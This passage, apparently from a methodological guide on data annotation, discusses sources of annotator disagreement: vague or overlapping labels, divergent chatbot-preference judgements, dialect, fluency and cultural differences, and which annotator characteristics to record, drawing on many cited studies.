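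Adding context is more promising when the team can name the missing fact. If the label depends on whether the man is a hunter, a sentence about the occasion would help more than a photograph that also shows his pose. If nobody knows the fact, the guidelines can tell annotators what to assume. In natural language inference, annotators conventionally assume that both sentences describe the same people and events. Even so, doubt about whether the sentences did was the only cause of disagreement for 12% of the items in Jiang and de Marneffe's first round, so the assumption needs examples too.

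### Labels that overlap or leave gaps

ImageNet-1k, a standard test for image recognition, gives each photograph one of 1,000 labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the test's 50,000 validation photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Many other labels were correct but arbitrary, because 33.3% of the photographs had several valid labels. Another 3.8% had no valid label.

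The team handled each kind of overlap differently. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" were separate labels for the same thing, so the team counted them as equivalent. A photograph of a desk might show a mouse, a keyboard and a phone, so annotators could give it all three labels. Annotators also kept asking whether a toy gun was a toy or a gun, so the team introduced a tag for toys, drawings and other imitations. Annotators could then label the object as a gun and record that it wasn't a real one.

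The number of photographs with several labels depends partly on the instructions. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an earlier relabelling that found several labels for about 15% of photographs and left another 6% unlabelled as ambiguous. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their initial rule that annotators label every visible object. They dropped that rule because some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked.

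They had also expected earlier studies of ImageNet's faults to let them write reliable guidelines in advance, but annotators' questions kept revealing new cases, and the team had to revise the definitions during the work. A search before labelling won't find every ambiguity, even in a dataset that researchers have examined for years.

Gaps often appear around a leftover label, as they did in the Arabic posts about "anxiety". In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) studied guidelines for sorting news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. "Other" was for events that didn't fit elsewhere. "Assassination" covered any body found with bullet wounds or signs of torture, whether or not the killers had targeted that person specifically. A language model that followed these guidelines put 30% of the "Other" reports under "Assassination".

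Tai and Li specified that "Other" applies when the report says too little about the attacker and the target, or when the event falls outside all the other types. They also limited "Assassination" to reports indicating that somebody had deliberately targeted the victim. They then tested the new wording on 1,045 more reports using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when a labeller misses cases of a label or applies it wrongly. F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "Other". It also rose from 0.73 to 0.77 for "Riot", although its definition hadn't changed.

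A second set of guidelines, for statements about European summits, had two conflicting rules. One put statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do under "Descriptive", while the other allowed statements about the future to count as claiming credit. Tai and Li report that the original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after training and discussion, but people working only from the published guidelines reached about 0.43. The original coders may have settled such conflicts among themselves without writing down what they decided.

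Tai and Li saw gains from rewording in language models but did not test the new wording on people. A further revision helped one model and made another worse. A team should therefore test its wording on the people or models that will do the labelling.

Tai and Li changed a rule only where the existing definition already implied the answer. They did not change how to label reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses, which the original coders had labelled sometimes as attacks on civilians and sometimes on combatants. A team still writing its guidelines would want a rule for these reports, but choosing one means deciding what counts as a civilian target. The people responsible for the dataset's purpose should make that decision.

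Labels can also divide a scale too finely. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the reference annotator relabelled 232 camera images three months after first labelling them and changed 54% of the exact labels. Where both the original and new labels described visibility, 94% of the new labels were within one step of the original, and 89% stayed on the same side of a simpler division into good and poor. A team with labels like these could use fewer steps if the purpose allows it.

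Other categories overlap because one sentence can do two things. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had students sort sentences from TED talks by whether they expressed feelings, judged people's behaviour or appraised things. Calling a book brave, for example, might both judge the writer's behaviour and appraise the book. The researchers allowed several labels per sentence and added an "Ambiguous" label to show which categories were hard to separate.

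### One word for several qualities

A "helpful" chatbot reply may be correct, brief, thorough, well laid out or easy to follow. Two annotators can both follow an instruction to choose the more helpful reply and still pick different ones because they care about different qualities.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of such splits in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and marked one reply as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each reply in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the scores in a pair as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

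Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, unless they gave only ties and slight preferences. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

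| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
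| Refusals | Refusing because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Differences in response length were the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53 when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Some prompts were unclear, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One reply described the server, while the other imitated its command line. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which may explain why refusals cause more of the disagreement there.

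Three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa, which counted only exact matches on the full set of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Their alpha, which gave credit for partial matches, was 0.68 and 0.62. They conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the replies without asking the annotators. For example, an annotator may have chosen between two replies of very different lengths because one contained a factual error.

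These splits matter because developers use preference data to train a reward model, then train a chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Ideally, a reward model would give two replies similar scores when people are divided over them. But Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one reply about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed.

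They tested this by measuring how well the gap between a model's scores for two replies separated pairs that significantly divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models, including two large models then among the best, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made almost no difference, because the models still gave each reply a single score. Models that predicted a spread of scores did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, but still missed many divided pairs. They were about as good as ordinary models at picking the reply that annotators preferred.

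Language models that judge other models' replies had a similar problem. One picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. It picked a winner less often in HelpSteer2, in 57.3% of the diverging pairs and 64.6% of the agreed ones.

A developer who collects only an overall preference may train a chatbot to write long replies without deciding that long replies are better. Asking about correctness, length and layout separately, or stating which matters most, would be clearer. If the developer wants to know what lengths people prefer, they can leave that question open and keep the individual labels.

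### A checklist for a new task

The causes above suggest questions to ask about a draft task before anybody labels:

| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Can a careful reader understand an item in two ways? | Fix the meaning of recurring phrases; otherwise accept each label that fits a reasonable reading. |
| Does the label depend on a person, time, place or comparison that the item leaves out? | Supply that fact, or state what to assume. |
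| Is the answer likely but not certain? | Give examples of how sure annotators must be. |
| Can an item fit two labels? | Allow both, give one priority, or merge them. |
| Do some items fit no label, or only a leftover one? | Add a label, or give the leftover label its own conditions. |
| Do neighbouring labels differ only in degree? | Show examples near the boundary, or use fewer steps. |
| Does the material include toys, drawings, quotations or jokes? | Decide whether an imitation counts, and consider a separate tag. |
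| Does one criterion cover several qualities? | Ask about them separately, or rank them. |
| Could length, layout, technical level or style affect the choice? | Describe the intended reader, or treat the differences as taste and keep them. |
| Can a chatbot's prompt mean several things? | State whether a good reply should ask, choose one meaning or cover several. |
| Might a reply refuse? | State when it should, and what a good refusal contains. |
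| Could annotators miss an error or differ over how much it matters? | Give them time and sources to check, and state how heavily to count it. |

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) offers a shorter set of headings for defining individual labels, drawn from a study of tutoring: core behaviour, necessary conditions, exclusions, boundaries, scope and edge cases.

### Working through a vague label

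*Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) describes a set of labels for Reddit posts. One label, "relationships", was defined only as "family and social relationships". Two others, for wanting to be thinner and for losing weight, were easy to confuse. Of 49 cases in which a language model applied a label that the human coders had not, 25 involved this kind of confusion.

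Suppose a team inherits "relationships" and wants to know how often people discuss those close to them. It might write down these competing readings, with an invented post for each:

- **A tie to a particular person:** "My sister has stopped calling." This is the core of the label, so the team *defines* it as any post that describes how the writer gets on with a relative, partner or friend.
- **A tie to something other than a person:** "I want a better relationship with food." The word matches but the purpose doesn't, so the *definition* excludes it.
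- **Belonging to an online group:** "This forum got me through the winter." The team finds this interesting but different, so it *splits* the label and adds "online community".
- **A person the post doesn't identify:** "She said it again today." The writer could mean a mother or a doctor. The team *adds context* by showing the earlier post in the thread.
- **A relationship the reader has to infer:** "Ate lunch alone again." One annotator may see loneliness and another just a lunch. The team *leaves this open*, accepts both answers and keeps the individual labels.

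*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends judging ambiguity against the definition a team intends to use, and reporting a range when some items remain ambiguous. If 30 of 100 posts clearly discuss relationships and another 10 could be labelled either way, the share is between 30% and 40%. With 50 ambiguous posts, the range would be 30% to 80%, and the team would have to revisit the definition.

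## Differences of language and culture among annotators

A team that checks its items for ambiguity will find only the interpretations its members know. Annotators who grew up with another dialect, language or set of customs may understand a comment differently, or apply a label to different things. Many of these differences are predictable enough to plan for.

### Dialect

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", and speakers of the dialect don't hear it as rude. In 2019, the toxicity detector Perspective, which was trained on crowdworkers' labels, scored the first sentence 95% for toxicity and the second 6%.

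In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of this bias in the labels of two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. The more likely this was, the more often crowdworkers had labelled the tweet "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35). Among tweets not labelled "offensive", a classifier trained on the first collection predicted that label for 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in the English typical of white users.

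The correlations can't show by themselves that annotators misjudged the dialect. The creators of the first collection had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, and that search may have picked up different kinds of tweets from different speakers. So Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 of the tweets. One group of workers saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat this as a clue to the author's race. A third group had instructions to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each group answered two questions about every tweet. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was:

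| What annotators learned about the author | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All of these reductions were statistically significant except the smallest, from 26.9% to 23.2%.

Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. We also can't tell from the experiment how speakers of the dialect would have labelled the tweets. A team that wants these speakers' judgement has to recruit them, and should expect them to disagree with each other too, as the Black annotators of reclaimed slurs did.

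Showing annotators the likely dialect is cheaper, but the team needs a reliable way to identify it. *DialectLLM* (Vicinanza et al., 2026) tested whether 17 language models could name the dialect of artificial conversations in nine national varieties of English. The best model averaged only about 70%, and Claude Opus 4.1 mistook 31% of the Canadian conversations for American ones. Newer models may do better, but it would be sensible to have a few dialect speakers check the labels before annotators see them.

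Oh and colleagues also had to find out which words and constructions people use in each country. They asked annotators how a form is used "in this locale", with four possible answers: never, rarely, commonly but not always, or so regularly that the American form would sound wrong. Their British annotator rated "ring" as common but optional, since "call" is also natural in Britain. Two British people could agree on that rating even if one prefers "call" and the other "ring", whereas they might answer "Would you say this?" differently.

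Oh and colleagues also asked annotators separately whether a chatbot should use the form. Every annotator rated the filler word "like" as common and said that a chatbot should avoid it. In some dialects they ruled out as many as 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference database. The researchers then showed other native speakers pairs of chatbot replies, one limited to the approved features and one with the full range that people use. The speakers preferred the limited version in 81% of pairs and the full version in 4%. If the researchers had asked only whether a sentence sounded natural, some annotators would probably have had a person in mind and others a chatbot.

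Annotators who are asked about their whole country know their own region best and may guess about the rest. For Nigerian English, Oh and colleagues recruited one Yoruba, one Igbo and one Hausa annotator. Asking about a country also suits questions about usage better than questions about feelings. If a team wants to know whether a comment offends its annotators, asking what people in their country generally find offensive would partly measure the annotators' beliefs about other people.

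### Fluency

Many annotators work in a language they read with difficulty. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three labelling platforms that operate in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. Most of the workers knew limited English. Two of the platforms gave instructions only in English, and the third added automatic translations that contained errors.

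Workers relied on Google Translate and on guides they wrote for each other in Spanish. The guides translated the labels and definitions, added examples, and explained how to keep an accuracy score high enough to avoid a ban. These aids make language problems harder for the client to see. According to Miceli and Posada, the platforms judge accuracy partly by comparing workers' answers with each other, and some guides helped workers stay close to the majority. If a popular guide mistranslates a definition, many workers may make the same mistake and agree almost perfectly.

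A client also can't assume that workers will ask when they don't understand. Many platforms had no way for workers to send feedback on a task, and one worker believed that asking anything in their platform's official chat channel would lead to a ban.

An "I don't understand" button is of limited help in identifying language difficulties. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found English-language comments, or to choose "I do not understand this message" instead. All of them had said that they read and wrote English well. Participants chose this option most often in the regions with the most native speakers of English. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose it for about 6% of comments, while the averages in the other five regions were between 2% and 4%.

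We don't know why. Perhaps native speakers notice when they are missing a reference, while others infer a meaning and move on, or perhaps people in some regions are more reluctant to admit confusion. Either way, a team can't treat a low rate of "I don't understand" responses as proof that annotators understood.

The study's hidden test comments could not have shown whether annotators understood what they read, because all five were plainly inoffensive. An annotator who understood nothing could have passed by marking every comment "not offensive at all". A better test of comprehension would include comments whose label depends on an idiom or slang, some of them offensive and some that only look offensive.

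The most direct remedy is to write the guidelines in the annotators' own language. If that is too expensive, a bilingual annotator can check the translation of the definitions and boundary examples, where a small error does the most damage. The team can also ask to see any guides that workers have written, which will show how workers understand the task, provided that nobody loses work for sharing them.

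### Labels that cover different things in another language

A Venezuelan worker who labelled objects in photographs told Miceli and Posada that most of the mistakes involved bathrooms. The worker didn't know what the American client would call a laundry sink, a common fixture in Latin American homes, and had trouble with the shower and the tap. What the worker considered a shower was "something else" to the platform.

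The worker could see the objects clearly, but a word and its dictionary translation may cover slightly different sets of objects, as Fleisig and colleagues point out in discussing this case. A client who looked only at the labels would think the annotator was careless. Such mismatches can affect a large part of a dataset, because clients often send English-language tasks to Spanish-speaking workers. On some platforms, nearly 75% of the workforce has been Venezuelan, according to earlier research cited in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025).

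Annotators who speak the same language can still disagree about which words to use. In one project at the Argentine company, workers had to invent labels for vehicles in "neutral Spanish", without Argentine idioms. Workers and managers repeatedly debated which words the client would consider neutral.

Some labels would fail even in a perfect translation, because they depend on one country's institutions or social divisions. Miceli and Posada found a "foreign language" label that meant any language except English, and a "mail truck" label whose examples were all United States Postal Service vehicles. Another task required workers to sort faces into "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous". These divisions made no sense to many of the Latin American workers. Definitions of hate speech often referred to groups protected by American law, which leaves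 out caste and economic class.

A worker who notices such a mismatch may still choose the client's answer. One worker said that clients would not consider a sentence like "kick the latinos out" hateful, although a Latino would read it differently, and that they would mark the worker's own judgement as wrong. Labels collected this way will show no disagreement between Latin American workers and American clients, even if the two groups disagree a good deal.

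For physical objects, pictures are the simplest way to clarify what a translated label covers. The guidelines can show several examples of each label and a few similar objects, such as a laundry sink beside a washbasin, with the correct label for each. To find the difficult cases, the team can ask two bilingual people to sort the same thirty photographs, one using the original labels and the other using the translated labels. Where their choices differ, the translated label may cover a different set of objects from the original.

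Someone from the place being studied should review any categories used to label people or behaviour. For *GENDIS*, a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, three reviewers each for India, Kenya and Nigeria checked the word lists the team would use to find relevant comments. They looked for mistranslations, wrong dialect labels and words with several meanings, and added missing slang and other terms. Only 776 of the 1,530 entries on the final lists appeared in the collected comments. Reviewers can explain what a word means locally, but the team still has to check whether people use it in the material it plans to label.

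### Offensiveness in eight regions

People who understand every word of a comment may still disagree about whether it is acceptable. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison discussed here and uses the same ratings as *D3CODE*.

The researchers recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions: Arab Culture, the Indian Cultural Sphere, Latin America, North America, Oceania, the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries), Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. Quotas limited the share of any one gender or age group in each region. The participants rated 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40 items, including test items, and every comment received ratings from at least three people in each region.

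The average rating was highest in the Arab region (1.19 on a scale that starts at 0) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in the Sinosphere and Oceania (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The exceptions were Western Europe and North America; Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian Cultural Sphere; and the Sinosphere and Oceania. The overall effect of region remained significant when Davani and colleagues controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status.

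These differences are reliable but not large. The gap between the highest and lowest regions was 0.39 points, while ratings within a single region had standard deviations of about 1.2 to 1.5. Region accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country for 2.9%, compared with 39.5% for differences between individuals. Half of the comments were likely to be contested, so an ordinary sample might show smaller gaps.

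Ratings could differ considerably between countries in the same region. Participants from China gave an average rating below 0.6, the lowest of any country, which pulled down the average for the Sinosphere. This may reflect Chinese norms or the particular people recruited, more than two thirds of whom were between 30 and 50 years old. The main results held when the researchers left China out. But a team that planned for "East Asian annotators" as one group could get quite different labels depending on which country most of them came from.

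#### Would a definition help?

Davani and colleagues gave half of the participants a definition of "extremely offensive language". The definition described profanity and "strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language" that uses fighting or hurtful words to insult a person or group. The other half used their own understanding of the term.

Regions differed somewhat less with the definition, but the differences were still clearly significant. The F statistic, which rises as differences between regions grow relative to other variation, was 15.2 with the definition and 19.0 without it.

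This fits the earlier experiments in which short definitions did little to make annotators consistent. The definition described only the top of the scale, so readers had to decide for themselves what counts as rude or vulgar, and customs differ on that. Longer rules with examples might narrow the gap further, but nobody in this study tried them. A team that needs one standard everywhere should therefore write detailed guidelines and check them in each region.

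#### The role of moral values

After rating the comments, participants filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It contains 36 statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard", and produces scores for six values: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity.

Differences in care, and to a lesser extent purity, statistically accounted for part of the regional differences in ratings. The effect seems to come more from individuals than from national character. People who scored one point above their country's average for care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on average, compared with 0.05 points for purity. Country averages had no significant effect once the researchers separated them from individual differences. In the Sinosphere, the relationship was reversed.

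Concern about harm may not itself make a person quicker to call a comment offensive. The participants answered the moral questions just after reading up to 40 comments, many of them unpleasant, and this may have affected their answers. Some other trait might also explain both the concern and the quicker judgement.

In *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues grouped participants into six clusters by their moral scores, without regard to where they lived. The clusters were unevenly distributed across regions. People who agreed most with all six values came mainly from the Indian Cultural Sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab region. Members of the smallest cluster, who agreed least with most of the values, came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere.

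They then divided agreement within each group by agreement between the group and everybody else, so a result above 1 means that members rated comments more like each other than like outsiders. The regions ranged from 1.00 for the Sinosphere to 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa. The moral clusters varied more widely, from 0.75 to 1.46. The lowest figure was for the cluster that agreed least with the moral statements, so rejecting the same values didn't lead its members to similar judgements.

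Agreement within each region was also very low, between 0.09 and 0.14 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Three annotators from one region, such as Latin America, therefore can't be expected to provide "the" regional view of a comment.

#### Which comments divide regions

Comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation divided the regions more than other comments did, even though the researchers had deliberately included many contested comments among the others. The regions did not always split in the same way. For example, most participants in Oceania and the Arab region found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most in the Indian Cultural Sphere did not. When a comment accused a Christian man of preying on children, most participants in the Indian Cultural Sphere found it offensive, while most in the Arab region did not. These comments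 are among the most contested in the dataset, and with as few as three ratings per region, two people could form a majority. Still, a team has good reason to look at such topics first, and little reason to assume that one region will always be stricter.

The choice of annotators can also affect a finished product. Perspective's toxicity scores matched the majority ratings from Latin America and the Arab region best, and those from Oceania and the Sinosphere worst. Toxicity is not quite the same as offensiveness, but the operators of a website in New Zealand might reasonably ask whose standard they are applying when they use Perspective. Davani and colleagues also warn that if people in one region find more comments offensive, it doesn't necessarily mean that moderators there should remove more, or that their labels are more correct.

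It is less clear how far these results apply to the safety of chatbot replies. *D3CODE* points to DICES, a separate dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, collected specifically to study disagreement between different groups of people. Annotators may hold a chatbot to a different standard from a person, as they did when they rejected dialect features in chatbot replies that they accepted from human speakers. A team that is collecting safety ratings should therefore test chatbot replies in each region instead of relying on results from social media comments.

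### Local annotators

An obvious way to handle cultural differences is to have local people label local material. *GENDIS* is a recent example. Three annotators from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled 3,200 comments from their own country. They first labelled whether a comment refers to gender, and then its stance. All nine used the same definitions, examples and rules.

The Indian and Kenyan panels agreed well on stance, with alphas of 0.83 and 0.72, but the Nigerian panel reached only 0.49. Of the Nigerian comments that most of the panel considered gender-related, 18.9% had no majority stance, compared with 1.0% in India and 3.1% in Kenya. Many of the difficult comments were short expressions such as *nwanyi oma*, Igbo for "good woman", or "man must hustle". One annotator could read "man must hustle" as encouragement, another as a plain description and a third as a stereotype about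 men.

With only three annotators per country, we can't tell whether Nigerian comments are harder, whether the annotators came from different linguistic communities, or whether these three had different opinions. Language may have contributed to the disagreement. The comments in the dataset contain 18 languages, and 30% to 40% of the comments in each country mix two or more. The panels did not know all of these languages, so annotators could use translation tools and flag comments they were unsure about. A team that recruits "Nigerian annotators" for such material needs to ask which languages they speak.

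Labels from one country are also a poor substitute for labels from another. Stance classifiers trained on comments from two of the countries and tested on the third had an average F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.67 for classifiers trained on comments from all three. Much of that drop could come from differences in language, and some may come from differences in how the panels judged similar comments.

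#### What community members notice

Even people from the same country, of similar age and race, can interpret a post differently. The study of gang-related tweets mentioned earlier, *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019), shows why. It used 1,851 tweets with images from young people connected to gangs in Chicago. Two local people and two social-work students labelled each tweet for aggression, loss and substance use.

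Both local annotators were African American and in their twenties. One was an outreach worker for a violence-prevention organisation and the other a member of the community. The students were also in their twenties, and one was African American. The students had studied the history of the area and its gangs, spent a week following twenty of the Twitter users, and labelled 100 practice posts with feedback. The researchers gave the local annotators no definitions of the labels because they wanted to learn how people from the community would define them.

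The two groups used "loss" and "substance use" at broadly similar rates. But the students labelled 2.9% and 4.8% of tweets as aggressive, while the local annotators labelled 13.4% and 20.3%. In nearly all their disagreements about aggression, the local annotators saw it and the students did not.

Interviews with the local annotators revealed some of the reasons. They could tell "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows membership, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. One recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and labelled the photograph as loss. They also identified the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed. The students sometimes had trouble with the text too, such as "asl", which stood for "as hell" in these tweets.

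If the researchers had used only students, they would probably never have discovered that hand gestures mattered. The students rarely disagreed about tweets with gestures, because neither student treated a gesture as a sign of aggression. They disagreed about aggression on only 5.7% of tweets, compared with 13.4% for the local annotators. A team that looked for problems by counting disagreements would have worried more about the local annotators, even though it was the students who missed the meaning of the gestures, and adding more students would not have helped.

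Local knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the local annotators labelled more tweets as aggressive because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have been reluctant to reinforce stereotypes about young Black people, who could face arrest if somebody misreads a post. Each group had only two people, the groups had different instructions, and the local annotators admitted they had sometimes selected the wrong label by mistake.

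A team can deal with differences in knowledge and differences in priorities separately. It can explain a gesture in the guidelines for annotators who don't know what it means. But local knowledge can't settle whether a missed threat is worse than a false accusation, because that depends on what the labels are for.

Community members' time is often scarce, so it makes sense to reserve it for the items that need it most. Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which tweets would divide the two groups, using image features such as guns and hand gestures. After only 50 tweets, its F1 was about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for a baseline that used only the overall rate of disagreement. A team could have both groups label a small batch, see which items divide them, and then send similar items to community members. It should also interview the community members about that batch, since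 a rare clue such as the prison card would be hard for any model to find.

### Questions to ask about a new task

The team can list likely axes of difference by showing about twenty raw items and the draft labels to one or two people from each group that will write, label or be affected by the material. They should answer separately so that the most confident person doesn't decide for everyone. They don't have to represent their group, because the aim at this stage is only to find differences worth testing.

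| Question | Example of a possible axis |
|---|---|
| Do annotators speak the dialect in which people wrote the items? | Outsiders rate ordinary African American English as offensive; speakers do not. |
| Can annotators comfortably read both the items and the guidelines? | Some follow the English definition and others a faulty translation. |
| Does each label cover the same things in every language involved? | Annotators draw the line between a laundry sink and a washbasin differently. |
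| Do any categories come from one country's laws, institutions or social divisions? | An insult about caste counts as hate speech for some annotators but is missing from the definition. |
| Do items mention religion, gender, sexuality or another social identity? | Majorities in different regions disagree about the same comment. |
| Does the label depend on what people consider polite, pure or harmful? | Annotators who care more about preventing harm give higher ratings. |
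| Could a phrase be a compliment to some people and a stereotype to others? | "Man must hustle" is encouragement or pressure to fit a role. |
| Do items contain gestures, places, people or events that outsiders would miss? | Only local annotators recognise a hand sign as disrespectful. |
| Do groups face different consequences if the label is wrong? | Some annotators fear a missed threat and others a false accusation. |
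| Should annotators report their own view or what is usual where they live? | One person answers from habit and another describes the country. |
| Could annotators lose money or work by giving an honest answer? | Workers copy the client's view, so a real difference never appears in the labels. |

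## Choosing which annotator characteristics to record

Many teams ask annotators to fill in a form with their age, gender, race, education and perhaps much more. The answers can show whose views are in the data, but the form takes up annotators' time and reduces their privacy, and most of the answers may explain little of the variation in ratings. In the study of eight regions, for example, region explained far less of this variation than differences between individuals did. A team therefore needs a reason for each question on the form.

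### Groups and individuals

Suppose 100 women and 100 men judge whether a comment is offensive, and 70 of the women and 55 of the men answer yes. The gap of 15 percentage points is worth reporting, but it doesn't help anyone guess a particular person's answer. The best guess is yes for both women and men, so we would guess correctly for 125 of the 200 people whether or not we knew their gender. If we picked one woman and one man at random, they would agree about half the time, and about one time in six (0.30 × 0.55) only the man would find the comment offensive.

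The ecological fallacy is the assumption that individuals behave like the average of their group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of white annotators, who may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, though this isn't true of every white annotator. A team makes this mistake if it recruits one woman to supply "the female view", or attributes a dissenting label to the annotator's age.

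### Dividing the variation

Ratings differ for many reasons besides group membership. Some comments are worse than others, and some annotators are stricter than others. A multilevel model estimates these differences together:

rating = overall average + item intercept + annotator intercept + effects of characteristics + remainder

The item intercept is how far ratings of one comment tend to be above or below the average. The annotator intercept is how strict or lenient one person is across everything they label. If the overall average is 2.0, a nasty comment adds 1.2, and a lenient annotator subtracts 0.5, the predicted rating is 2.7. If that annotator gives a 3, the remainder is 0.3.

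The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that comes from one kind of grouping. For example, an intraclass correlation of 0.6 for items means that 60% of the variance comes from differences between items. The intraclass correlation for items also measures how similar different annotators' ratings of the same item tend to be.

These shares vary greatly between tasks. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), differences between questions accounted for 34% of the variance in correctness scores and differences between annotators for about 1%. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences, and annotators accounted for 29% of the variance and item difficulty for 7%. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third when all three annotators' ratings were counted, first when one annotator was left out and last when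 a different one was left out.

A characteristic such as age can account for only part of the difference in general strictness between annotators, so the most it can explain through strictness is limited by the annotators' share of the variance. Annotators can still disagree often when that share is small. If one person objects to swearing and another to insults about religion, they may have the same average rating and still disagree about most comments. Such reactions to particular items made up another 23% of the variance in the emoji study. The health-literacy model did not estimate them separately, so they would be part of its unexplained 65%.

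### Annotator characteristics in four datasets

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for characteristics that matter in four English datasets of harmful language, with more than 205,000 annotations by over 8,000 people. They tested up to 19 annotator characteristics, features of the text such as the number of slurs, and combinations of the two. With thousands of possible effects, some would look important by chance, so their method pulls weak and uncertain estimates towards zero. An effect survived if its 90% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, excluded zero.

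| Dataset | Annotator characteristics that survived on their own | Examples of surviving interactions |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | None | Age with hateful words; gender with names of people |
| Measuring Hate Speech | None | Political ideology with age; education with expressions of uncertainty |
| D3CODE, in two halves | Concern for care, in both halves | Gender with slurs about prostitution |
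| Toxic comments, in three samples | Whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment; whether they wanted it removed | Having been a target of toxic comments with views on technology |

An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. In POPQUORN, hateful words had little effect on younger annotators' ratings, but the effect grew with the annotator's age. Comparing average ratings by age would largely miss this. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

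Some interactions arise only from which annotators happened to label which comments. Hindu annotators seemed to find comments with many misspellings and slang words less hateful, but when Maurer and colleagues inspected the data, they found that these annotators had happened to receive more such comments. A team that looked only at the statistics might have wrongly attributed the pattern to culture.

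The two characteristics that remained for the toxic comments barely describe the annotator. Someone who wants a comment removed will tend to rate it as toxic, so asking about removal is more like collecting a second label.

For D3CODE, Maurer and colleagues also tested whether effects would recur with new annotators. They randomly split the annotators, who had all labelled the same comments under the same guidelines, into two halves with similar mixes of characteristics. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. The true overlap may be greater, because some real effects will narrowly miss the threshold in one half. Still, a pattern found in one panel may not appear in the next, even if their recorded characteristics are similar.

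### Why an earlier analysis found group differences

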